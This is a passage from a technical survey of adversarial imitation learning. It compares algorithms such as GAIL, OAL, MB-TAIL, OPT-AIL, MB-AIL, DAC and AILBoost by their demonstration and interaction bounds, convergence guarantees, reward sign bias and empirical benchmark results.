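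The reward learner controls the first error with a no-regret algorithm. Whatever policies the algorithm faces, the rewards it chooses do almost as well, on average, as the best single reward chosen in hindsight. The shortfall usually shrinks as 1/√K. If the reward class contains the true reward, the chosen rewards do almost as well as that one too. However, the algorithm works only from samples. Sampling error in the learner's own trajectories averages out because each episode supplies a new trajectory, but error in the demonstrations remains because the algorithm reuses the same N recordings in every episode.

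With known transitions, the policy learner could compute the best policy for rₖ, and the policy error would never be positive because the expert's policy is one of the candidates. With unknown transitions, the learner uses optimism instead, acting as if the most favourable environment that fits its data were real. Its estimate of its policy's value is then at least the expert's value under rₖ, so the policy error is at most the amount by which this estimate is too high. A large overestimate means that the policy visits transitions that the learner has estimated poorly. Running the policy produces data about those transitions, so large overestimates can't continue for long.

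### Does an imitator need to explore?

Deliberate exploration can help when demonstrations are few, because the learner strays into states that no recording covers and has to find out what its actions do there. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that exploration is unnecessary with unlimited demonstrations, because cloning then recovers the expert. They ran their algorithm, OAL, in a small finite environment with and without a bonus for visiting poorly known state-action pairs, using 400 random seeds for each number of demonstrations. The learner's accumulated loss was consistently lower with the bonus, even when the demonstrations had supplied its initial transition model.

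OAL works with costs. After each episode it raises the cost of pairs the learner visits more often than the expert does, lowers the cost of pairs it visits less often, and keeps every cost between 0 and 1. The policy also takes only one small step, so the algorithm never has to solve for an optimal policy. With costs of up to 1 per step, the average gap over K episodes is of order

√(H⁴|S|²|A|/K) + √(H³|S||A|/N),

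where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The second term doesn't shrink with practice. The two are equal when K = H|S|N, so with 20 states, 100 steps and 10 demonstrations, this bound barely improves after about 20,000 episodes.

### Exploring first and imitating afterwards

*Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents MB-TAIL, an algorithm that separates exploration from imitation. It first runs a reward-free exploration method, which collects trajectories until the learned transition model predicts the value of every policy under every reward to within a set error. It then imitates the expert entirely inside the model. The final value gap between the expert and the learned policy is at most twice the model's error, plus twice the error in the estimate of the expert's occupancy measure, plus the optimisation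 error.

MB-TAIL extends the idea behind MIMIC-MD to unknown transitions to estimate the expert's occupancy measure. It clones a policy from half of the demonstrations and runs that policy in the environment. As long as the cloned policy stays in states where it copies a deterministic expert, it produces trajectories with the same probabilities as the expert would, so they can serve as additional expert data. As in MIMIC-MD, the other half of the demonstrations is used only to estimate the contribution of trajectories that leave those states. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. With 100 demonstrations in a small environment with a trap, MB-TAIL had a smaller value gap than OAL after the same number of interactions.

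MB-TAIL needs a model that is accurate everywhere, including in states no imitator would choose to visit. It also relies on counting visits to individual states. The number of groups can replace |S| in the bounds, but only if the designer supplies a grouping of states that share the same rewards, transitions and expert actions.

### From tables to function classes

*Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces tables with functions that are linear in d known features. It also covers a learner that cannot interact with the environment but has an additional set of recordings from another source. The algorithm for that case is deliberately pessimistic about transitions the extra recordings don't cover, because the learner can't test them.

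OPT-AIL, the 2024 algorithm of Xu and colleagues, works with general classes of rewards and of Q-functions, which estimate how much reward follows an action. Exploration bonuses based on counts are hard to compute for neural networks, so OPT-AIL chooses the Q-function that minimises

(squared inconsistency with past transitions) − λ × (estimated value of the starting state).

The second term favours the most optimistic of the functions that fit the data about equally well. The reward learner maximises the gap between the expert and all past policies together. Practitioners had already found that training a discriminator on old trajectories works well, and one reason is that this is a no-regret algorithm.

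OPT-AIL matched or beat five other methods on eight simulated control tasks, with 500,000 steps of interaction and five seeds. With a single demonstration, it was the only method to reach or approach expert performance on tasks such as Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop. Xu and colleagues state that OPT-AIL's bound improves on that of behavioural cloning by a factor of H. That factor comes from giving cloning a separate policy class for every step, and it disappears if cloning shares one policy across steps.

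The table puts these results on the common scale. |R|, |Q| and |P| are the sizes of the classes of rewards, Q-functions and transition models. For linear features, d is the number of features. For general classes, it measures roughly how often a learner's estimates can fit all its past data and still be wrong about new data. The last row is MB-AIL, which Li, Zhou and Zhang introduced in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. In that row, σ² is the variance of an episode's total reward, and σ_E² is the same variance for the expert. The right-hand columns use ε = 0.01, 100 steps, 20 states, two actions, d = 10, a variance of 0.25 and classes whose sizes each have a logarithm of 10. They ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

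| Method | Setting | Demonstrations N | Episodes K | N at ε = 0.01 | K at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAL | Finite states | \|S\|/ε² | H²\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² | 200,000 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| MB-TAIL | Finite states, deterministic expert | √H \|S\|/ε | H\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² | 20,000 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Liu and colleagues | Linear features | Hd²/ε² | H²d³/ε² | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| OPT-AIL | General classes | log \|R\|/ε² | H²d log(\|R\|\|Q\|)/ε² | 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
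| MB-AIL | General classes | σ_E² log \|R\|/ε² | σ²d log \|P\|/ε² | 25,000 | 250,000 |

The OAL row uses Xu and colleagues' conversion for a deterministic expert. Shani and colleagues' own theorem implies H|A| times as many demonstrations. The numbers are upper bounds from different settings, so they can't be used to rank the algorithms, and most are far above what practical methods use. Every method except MB-AIL has a power of the horizon H in its episode count.

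### MB-AIL and the variance of returns

MB-AIL learns a transition model and a reward at the same time. Each episode has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its trajectory to the data.
2. Update the reward with a no-regret algorithm, which compares the learner's total reward in past episodes with the average in the demonstrations.
3. Keep every transition model in the class whose log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed margin of the best one.
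4. Choose the policy and the model, from those that remain, that together give the highest value under the current reward.

The fourth step makes the algorithm optimistic. The algorithm visits uncertain parts of the environment only if they might lead to reward under a currently plausible objective, so unlike MB-TAIL, it never tries to learn the whole environment.

Its guarantee is of "second order", meaning that the bound shrinks with the variance of returns. For a value gap of ε, sufficient numbers are, up to logarithmic factors,

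N = σ_E² log |R|/ε² + log |R|/ε

K = (1 + σ²d log |P| + σ² log |R|)/ε² + (d log |P| + log |R|)/ε.

The horizon appears only inside logarithms. A total reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which occurs when 0 and 1 are equally likely. Suppose instead that an expert controlling a robot gets a total reward of 1, or 0 if the robot falls, which happens in one episode in a hundred. The variance is then about 0.01. With log |R| = 10 and ε = 0.01, N drops from about 26,000 at the maximum variance to about 2,000.

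That figure is optimistic, because σ_E² is the largest variance under any reward in the class, while the example used only one. A driver who picks one of two equally good roads at random has a constant return under the true reward. If the class also contains a reward of 1 for taking the left road, σ_E² is still 0.25. The true reward is unknown, so the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each road. The simple formula for K uses the largest variance over all policies as well as all rewards in the class. A more detailed version of the theorem uses only the policies that the algorithm runs, which helps if their returns vary less as they improve.

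Even with no randomness, K contains a 1/ε² term, because the reward learner's shortfall is 1/√K. Li, Zhou and Zhang obtain 1/ε for deterministic systems only by allowing that shortfall as error in addition to ε.

### Estimating a reward and a model instead of a policy

Li, Zhou and Zhang explain the difference between cloning and adversarial imitation by what each has to estimate. Cloning estimates the expert's policy, while MB-AIL estimates a reward from demonstrations and a model of the environment from interaction, then computes a policy from the two. If the reward class contains only one reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. Shani and colleagues' experiments somewhat support the idea that a small reward class can be enough. With 10 demonstrations on MuJoCo tasks, OAL with linear costs did almost as well as OAL with a neural network cost, and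 both outperformed GAIL.

Randomness in the environment also affects the two approaches differently. With a deterministic expert, cloning needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations even if the environment is random, since it only has to copy actions. MB-AIL needs on the order of σ_E²/ε², because a random environment makes the expert's average reward harder to estimate. Li, Zhou and Zhang call this a fundamental gap. MB-TAIL, an adversarial method, is a counterexample, at least with finitely many states. It needs only on the order of 1/ε demonstrations in a random environment because it reruns a cloned policy to average out the randomness. The gap seems to come from estimating the expert's visits by counting them in the recordings. Nobody has yet shown how to extend MB-TAIL's estimator to general function classes.

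In their experiments, Li, Zhou and Zhang gave each method 64 demonstrations and averaged the scores over three seeds. They also report roughly how many steps OPT-AIL and MB-AIL needed to reach "optimal performance".

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
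| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

MB-AIL used about a third of the steps and was far ahead on Humanoid. OPT-AIL scored only a third of the expert's value on that task, so its 220,000 steps can't be the number needed to match the expert, and presumably mark where it stopped improving. GAIL's low score there is probably also due to the small number of steps, since it beat the expert in the original experiments after 75 million.

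Another test was meant to show that rewards are simpler than policies. On Walker2d, cutting the width of the reward network from 256 units to 128 hardly changed the score, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units to 256 reduced it from 4,170 to 705. But Ho and Ermon's policies had two layers of only 100 units and matched the expert on their version of the walker. A network of 256 units can therefore very probably represent a good walking policy, and the drop in score is more likely due to a failure of training than to the complexity of the policy.

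### Lower bounds on practice

Li, Zhou and Zhang also prove that some interaction is unavoidable when demonstrations are few. In their worst case, the learner sees a random starting state and chooses an action with two parts. One part affects the chance of falling into a dead end, and how it does so depends on an unknown model. The other part affects the reward of the state in which the learner then stays for the rest of the episode. Any method that reaches a gap of ε with probability at least one half needs, up to constants,

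N ≥ σ²/ε² and K ≥ max{1, σ²(log |P|)² e^(−N)/ε²}.

A lower bound on K that covers every method must include the factor e^(−N) in some form. Behavioural cloning needs no interaction, so the bound must become trivial once there are enough demonstrations to clone.

The upper and lower bounds on the number of demonstrations differ by a factor of log |R|. Li, Zhou and Zhang suspect that this gap will be hard to close, because the theory of behavioural cloning has a similar gap involving the size of the policy class.

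The MB-AIL paper describes its method's use of interaction as optimal up to logarithmic factors when demonstrations are scarce. However, the lower bound on interaction is usually large only when there are too few demonstrations for any method to reach the target. With ε = 0.005, σ² = 0.25 and log |P| = 10, and ignoring constants, the lower bound on the number of episodes K is a million times e^(−N), which falls to a single episode at about 14 demonstrations. The lower bound on the number of demonstrations N is 10,000, so a method with enough demonstrations to succeed faces no meaningful lower bound on interaction. The exception is when σ is about as small as ε, but MB-AIL's upper bound on interaction is then much larger than the lower bound. How much interaction an adversarial method needs with a realistic number of demonstrations remains an open question.

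### Demonstrations without actions

If the recordings show only states, cloning is impossible and the learner has to practise. For example, a video of a car staying in its lane doesn't show which way the driver turned the wheel. If the steering were connected in reverse, a driver who knew this could produce the same video, so no number of videos would tell the learner how to steer.

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies imitation with discounted rewards, in environments whose transitions and rewards are linear in d known features. Its policy learner uses two kinds of optimism. The first adds a bonus to the reward of poorly known state-action pairs. On its own, this can make value estimates grow without limit, because each round's bonuses feed into the next round's estimates.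 The second therefore treats a poorly known pair as if it may lead to a "heaven" state, which gives the maximum reward forever. The more uncertain a pair is, the more weight this fixed value has, and the less a runaway estimate matters. The guarantee holds even if the reward changes from one episode to the next, so the method can serve as the policy learner in imitation.

Li, Zhou and Zhang list the resulting bounds for state-only imitation. Here W limits the length of the reward's weight vector, rewards are at most 1 per step, and ε is the gap in total discounted reward.

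| | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) | W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| Interaction | d³/((1 − γ)^4.5 ε²) | d/((1 − γ)²ε²) |

The number of demonstrations needed is known up to constants and logarithms, but the upper and lower bounds on the number of interactions differ by a factor of 10 million with 10 features and γ = 0.99. As the reversed steering suggests, the lower bound contains no factor like e^(−N).

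### Two regularisers and a faster rate

A result from 2026 appears to beat the 1/ε² bounds for both demonstrations and interaction. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty to each side of the game. On the policy side, the value of every policy loses τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed reference policy, added up over the episode. If the reference chooses actions uniformly, this amounts to GAIL's entropy bonus; it can also be a cloned policy. On the reward side, the objective loses

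(α/2) × Σₕ [ω × (expert's mean squared reward) + (1 − ω) × (learner's mean squared reward)],

where the sum runs over the H steps and ω, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two sources of data. The reward learner maximises the penalised gap between expert and learner, and the policy learner minimises it. With α, τ and ω fixed, the average policy and average reward come within order

1/K + 1/N

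of the solution of this game. The result holds for experts who choose at random and doesn't require a small variance.

Both improvements come from curvature. On the reward side, the quadratic penalty turns a sampling error of order 1/√N into a loss of order 1/(αN), as in the earlier example of a single scaled discriminator. Zhou and colleagues use half the curvature to cancel the sampling error and the other half to keep the reward's updates stable between episodes.

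The policy penalty has a similar effect on planning errors. Suppose two actions are equally good, but the learner overrates one of them by 0.1. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, it chooses that action with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5 and loses 0.00125 in the regularised objective. This loss grows with the square of the error. A learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate can lose almost 0.1 from an error of the same size, if the other action is slightly less than 0.1 better.

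If the estimation error in episode k is 1/√k, squaring it makes the average over many episodes shrink faster. Over 10,000 episodes, the error averages about 0.02, while the squared error, 1/k, averages about 0.001. Over K episodes, the average error shrinks as 1/√K and the average squared error as (log K)/K.

None of this contradicts the lower bounds of order 1/ε², which concern the ordinary value gap and not the gap in the penalised game. A short calculation shows how far apart the two gaps can be. For rewards between −1 and 1 per step and a uniform reference policy, the ordinary value gap can exceed the regularised one by as much as

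αH/2 + τH log |A|.

With 100 steps, two actions and α = τ = 1, that allows an extra loss of 119, when the largest possible gap is 200, so a learner could solve the penalised game perfectly and still have no useful guarantee on the task.

Weakening both penalties reduces this bias but loses the faster rate. Suppose the target is a gap of 1 in an episode with a maximum total reward of 100, which corresponds to ε = 0.01 on the common scale, and let log |R| be 10. Ignoring constants, the number of demonstrations is H log |R|/(αε), where ε is now the unscaled gap of 1.

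| | α = 1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for the regularised gap | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Largest bias from the reward penalty | 50 | 0.5 |

Only the second column controls the ordinary gap to the required accuracy, and it uses 100,000 demonstrations, the same number as OPT-AIL. Weakening the policy penalty from τ = 1 to 0.01 also multiplies the planning part of the interaction count by 100. A reference policy close to the expert would reduce the penalty's bias, so using a good cloned policy as the reference could allow a stronger penalty.

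The interaction count also grows quickly with the horizon H. With rewards of up to 1 per step, its main term is of order H⁵/(τε), compared with H⁴/ε² for OPT-AIL. If τ is 1 and the remaining factors are equal, the new bound is smaller only when the regularised gap ε is below 1/H. For a 100-step episode, ε would have to be below 0.01, while the total reward can be as high as 100.

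## Whether training finds the policy the theory assumes

The bounds of Chen and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues take the optimisation error ε as given. If training stops far from the smallest measured distance any policy could reach, ε is large and more demonstrations don't reduce it. The proofs that gradient training makes ε small cover algorithms that differ considerably from the ones people run.

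### Why gradient steps can miss the minimum

Ho and Ermon's problem is convex in the occupancy measure, but training adjusts network weights. Averaging the weights of two policies doesn't average their occupancy measures, so the problem isn't convex in the policy's weights, and the discriminator's objective isn't concave in its weights either. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that in such games alternating gradient steps can cycle or settle at points that aren't guaranteed to be equilibria.

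Cycling can happen in much simpler games too. Let x be the learner's probability of steering left minus the expert's, and let the discriminator have a single weight y, the reward for steering left. The learner steers left more often when y is positive, and the discriminator lowers y when x is positive. With step size η, each round changes the pair to

x + ηy and y − ηx.

The solution is x = y = 0, but every round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so with η = 0.1 the pair is 64 per cent further from the solution after 100 rounds. If the two sides take turns, as in GAIL, the distance stops growing but the pair circles the solution for ever. The average policy over a full circle matches the expert, though hardly any of the individual policies do.

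A penalty of (μ/2)y² on the discriminator damps the motion. With μ = 0.3, the distance now shrinks by about 1 per cent per round, even with simultaneous steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a Kullback–Leibler penalty for a similar purpose in a game that trains simulators. That penalty ensures the game has only one saddle point.

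### Convergence to a stationary point

Chen and colleagues add two regularisers to GAIL's objective, a quadratic penalty on the reward's weights and a term such as causal entropy for the policy. They also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of fixed features, which makes the discriminator's side of the game concave, but the policy can still be a neural network. They prove that after on the order of 1/ε rounds, with on the order of 1/ε samples per batch, the expected squared sizes of the gradients add up to at most ε in at least one round.

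Small gradients show only that small changes to the weights would barely help either side, so the measured distance may still be far from its minimum. If the car strays from its lane with probability 0.01 per step and steers back from the verge with probability q, its long-run share of time in the lane is q/(q + 0.01). When q is one in a million, that share is about 0.0001, although it could be 0.99. A network usually produces q by applying a logistic function to some number θ, and the derivative of the share with respect to θ is also about 0.0001. Its square is 10⁻⁸, so this terrible policy would pass almost any test for a stationary point. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the near-minimiser that the generalisation theorem in the same paper requires.

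The proof also requires that every available policy settle into its long-run behaviour at a common rate, and that the policy's step size be at most μ/5 times the reward's. The experiments use μ = 0.3, so the policy's step size would have to be at most 6 per cent of the reward's.

The experiments used Acrobot, Mountain Car and Hopper, with five runs each. To mimic the fixed-feature case, Chen and colleagues froze the first two layers of a reward network at their random starting values and trained only the last. Training all the layers gave slightly better policies but was less stable and took longer. Ten reward steps per round worked about as well as one.

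### Convergence to the best policy

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for networks with one very wide hidden layer. After T rounds, the expected distance between expert and learner, measured by the reward class, is of order 1/√T plus a bias from the regulariser. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The weights of a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values, so its output is almost linear in them. The objective is then almost concave in the reward's weights, and a standard argument limits how much better any fixed reward could have done than the rewards chosen in training.
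2. The policy takes natural gradient steps, which rescale the gradient to undo the flattening caused by small probabilities like the q above. Each step lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's actions from the expert's by an amount proportional to the current value gap, apart from estimation errors.
3. That divergence starts at no more than log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. The gaps therefore can't add up to much, and their average shrinks.

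The conditions are far from practice.

| | The theorem | The original GAIL experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One hidden layer, output weights fixed | Two hidden layers, all weights trained |
| Width | Of order T⁶, or 10¹² for 100 rounds | 100 |
| Actions | Finitely many | Continuous on the MuJoCo tasks |
| Transitions | Linear in an infinite set of random features | Simulated physics with contacts |
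| Result | One of the T policies, picked at random | A single trained policy |

The theorem also assumes that no policy met during training visits the expert's state-action pairs too rarely. This rules out some worrying failures, such as a car that nearly always steers to the right in the lane. The guarantee covers the random mixture of policies, so it could hold for a learner that circled as in the example even if the latest policy was poor. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves convergence for a wider class of games, general neural games, but again only for networks whose width grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

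### An objective that moves the target

Even a perfect optimiser would sometimes miss the expert's policy. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models training as a system of differential equations and finds that, with the entropy bonus, training generally can't stay at the expert's policy. Once the learner matches the expert, GAIL's reward is constant, so the bonus pushes the learner towards more random behaviour.

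As a single-step example of the shift, if the expert steers left with probability 0.9 and the entropy weight λ is 0.1, GAIL's solution steers left with probability 0.86. With λ = 0, as in most of Ho and Ermon's experiments, the expert's policy is an equilibrium again, but that doesn't guarantee that training converges to it.

Luo and colleagues design a correction that cancels the drift and prove that it makes the expert's policy stable. The proof covers one-step episodes and a learner that starts close enough to the solution, and the correction uses the expert's action probabilities, which a real learner doesn't have. A practical version adds a regularising term to the objective. This version sped up convergence and reduced the swings in the learning curves on five MuJoCo tasks with four demonstrations.

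### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The sign of the reward causes a more damaging fault. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and the variant log D is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that when an episode can end early, the first reward encourages the learner to prolong it and the second encourages the learner to end it, whatever the discriminator has learned.

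Their example has a start, a halfway point and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. The learner can also turn back at the halfway point. Suppose the learner has just matched the expert, so D is 0.5 for both of the expert's moves. Suppose also that D is 0.01 for turning back. The table gives the learner's total discounted reward for γ = 0.99.

| Behaviour | log D | −log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D), with rewards continuing after the goal |
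|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −1.4 | 1.4 | 69.3 |
| Turn back once | −6.6 | 2.1 | 68.6 |
| Back and forth for ever | −263.9 | 35.3 | 35.3 |

The reward −log(1 − D) gives a learner that already imitates perfectly an incentive to stop. The reward log D makes the expert's route the best one, but it fails on a walking robot. If D is 0.5 at every step of a good walk, walking indefinitely earns −69.3 with a discount factor of 0.99. Falling over at once earns more, −4.6, even if D is only 0.01 for the fall, because it ends the episode.

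The theory doesn't run into this problem because it gives every policy an occupancy measure with the same total weight. An episode that stops has less weight than one that continues. Kostrikov and colleagues restore the missing weight by adding an absorbing state, which the learner enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator assigns this state a reward like any other. In the last column, reaching the goal leads to a state where the expert also spends its time, so the reward there continues and the direct route earns more. In the example of the falling robot, the expert is rarely in the absorbing state. If D is 0.01 there too, the penalty for falling rises from 4.6 to about 460.

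AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but it has the same problem early in training. The discriminator easily tells an untrained learner from the expert, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the learner gets the highest return by ending the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 everywhere, so the Hopper agent received a reward of log 2 for every step it stayed upright. Without any demonstrations, it scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. Some of GAIL's success on Hopper and Walker may therefore come from its reward always being positive. That can't explain its success on HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, training with the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state failed completely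 with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

### Reusing old experience

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) combines the absorbing state with a way to reduce the amount of interaction GAIL needs. It keeps all past transitions in a replay buffer and trains both networks on samples from it, recomputing each reward with the latest discriminator. Given four demonstrations per task, DAC reached scores comparable to GAIL's with about a tenth of the interaction.

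DAC trains its discriminator on a replay buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far. Weighting each old sample by how likely the current policy is to produce it would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate and make training noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that DAC worked anyway, though this isn't guaranteed. Suppose an expert turns left in half of all episodes and right in the rest, and the learner turned left in its first 1,000 episodes. The quickest way to make the buffer match the expert is to turn right in the next 1,000. The buffer then matches the expert even though the current policy always turns right.

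*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* introduces AILBoost, an algorithm that returns the weighted mixture itself and picks one of its policies at the start of each episode. Each round trains a discriminator to separate the expert from the mixture, then trains a new policy on the resulting reward. The new policy enters with weight α, and all older weights shrink by a factor of 1 − α. With α = 0.05, a policy's weight falls from 0.05 to below 0.004 after 50 further rounds. The buffer uses the same weights, so the discriminator trains on the behaviour of the mixture that the algorithm will return.

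AILBoost would be a gradient method on occupancy measures, where the problem is convex, if each new policy were the best response to its reward. In practice, it trains each new policy from the previous one for a limited number of steps, so the guarantee is only approximate. On five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three seeds each, AILBoost matched the expert from a single demonstration and did better overall than DAC, IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning. The largest difference was on the hardest task, making a humanoid stand, where IQ-Learn failed.

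Too few discriminator updates generally hurt performance, and more policy updates per discriminator update slowed learning, even when the policy eventually reached the expert's level.

### Half a million training runs

By 2021 there were many such modifications and few fair comparisons. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five were MuJoCo walking and running tasks. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with human demonstrations and one with machine demonstrations. Each agent had 11 demonstrations, thinned to every twentieth state-action pair.

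The study drew the settings at random, which is fairer than changing one at a time because the best value of one setting often depended on another. It judged each option by the 95th percentile of the runs that used it, which is roughly what someone would get from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. The score was an average over the whole of training, so it rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy.

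The study confirmed the sign bias. On tasks with episodes of varying length, −log(1 − D) performed far better than the other rewards without the absorbing state, but adding that state removed the advantage. FAIRL's reward, which gives the least to pairs the learner neglects, performed worst. Reusing old data was necessary for learning with little interaction. How the program rescaled its observations often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, so small differences between published methods should be interpreted with caution.

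Starting training from a cloned policy helped very little, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to shorten training considerably. The policy quickly got worse because the untrained discriminator and value estimates gave it meaningless updates. This result is consistent with the later language-model experiment, in which the discriminator needed a warm-up.

### Discriminators that memorise

With few demonstrations, a flexible discriminator can memorise the recorded state-action pairs. It then gives the policy no more reward for closely imitating the expert than for acting arbitrarily. Regularisers limit this memorisation. A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes in the discriminator's output, spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, weight decay shrinks the weights, and dropout switches off random units during training.

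Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning but rarely used in this field, did as well as the gradient penalty and only slightly worse than spectral normalisation. Both needed strong settings, and dropout worked best when it removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, a well-tuned agent did very well with no regulariser, so regularisation mattered mainly on Humanoid and the hand tasks.

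This is relevant to the gradient-penalty experiment of Xu and colleagues, which used only easy tasks. Very different regularisers work about equally well, which suggests that regularisation in general matters more than any particular bound on slopes.

Without a regulariser inside its network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Chen and colleagues' proof requires the reverse, a policy that changes much more slowly than the reward. Step sizes for different networks aren't strictly comparable, but slow discriminators seem to work for a reason the convergence theory doesn't cover. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate itself acts as a regulariser.

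### Human demonstrations

On the door and hammer tasks, several of the best choices changed with the source of the demonstrations.

| Choice | Machine demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | AIRL's | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | States and actions | States alone |
| Discriminator's size | Of little importance | Smaller is better |
| Regularisation | Helpful | More important |

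Human demonstrators pause to think, so in the same state they may either do nothing or make the decisive move, and their choice can depend on more than the current state. They also decided when the task was finished, whereas the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The learner therefore probably could not match their behaviour exactly. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the Jensen–Shannon divergence works better in this situation because it is bounded, unlike AIRL's reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.

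Two tasks are weak evidence for any particular recommendation, but they show that rankings based on machine demonstrations, which most experiments in this field use, may not hold for human demonstrations.

### A reward found by search

All the rewards so far come from divergences or from adjustments by hand. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let a language model propose them as short pieces of code. Each candidate trained a policy on a small version of the game Space Invaders, and the search kept those whose policies ended up closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. It tried 200 candidates in three hours. The winner, which they call DAIL, is

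½ × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the discriminator's estimate of log(ρ_E/ρ_π). In terms of D this simplifies to D³/(D² + (1 − D)²).

| x | D | log D | −log(1 − D) | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 2.13 | 0.86 |

DAIL's reward is almost zero for behaviour at x = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random policies, while GAIL's is still 18 per cent of its reward for a perfect match. DAIL's reward also never exceeds 1, whereas GAIL's has no upper limit. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method that clips GAIL's reward because its sharp rise near D = 1 makes learning unstable. Orsini and colleagues had found only small gains from clipping, so the low end of the reward curve may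 matter more than the high end.

On Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20 per cent and raised the return by 12.5 per cent compared with GAIL. It also led on two other small games and on most measures across five MuJoCo tasks, where AIRL had a slightly higher median. But the advantage depends on the regulariser. These are average scores on the three games, with 1 for the expert.

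| Regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

GAIL without a regulariser performs as well as DAIL with the gradient penalty, the standard setting in the main comparison. With weight decay, DAIL leads by 0.20, but by only about 0.06 if we leave out the game used for the search. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in Orsini and colleagues' study, is GAIL's worst here. The settings came from that study, so they may not suit these games.

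DAIL doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. Its reward is always positive, so the incentive to prolong episodes remains.

### Language models, robots and a table-top game

Work on larger models has adopted many of these remedies. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses replay buffers, several discriminator steps per policy step and clipped rewards to train language models to reason. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator with a program that checks answers. It trains the discriminator alone for 20 steps, uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and mixes old samples with new ones so that the discriminator can still detect earlier faults. It also gives the discriminator only answers that pass the check, since wrong answers would be too easy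 to tell from human ones. *TAD* also trains its discriminator on old samples, but updates the robot's policy only from the current batch, which avoids part of DAC's mismatch.

Stable training can still produce a bad policy. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top game in which players strike a ball with a peg, trained GAIL for about 5 million steps. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent. A discriminator that can't distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, so the implied Jensen–Shannon divergence was about 0.013. By that measure the learner had almost matched the expert, yet it played poorly.

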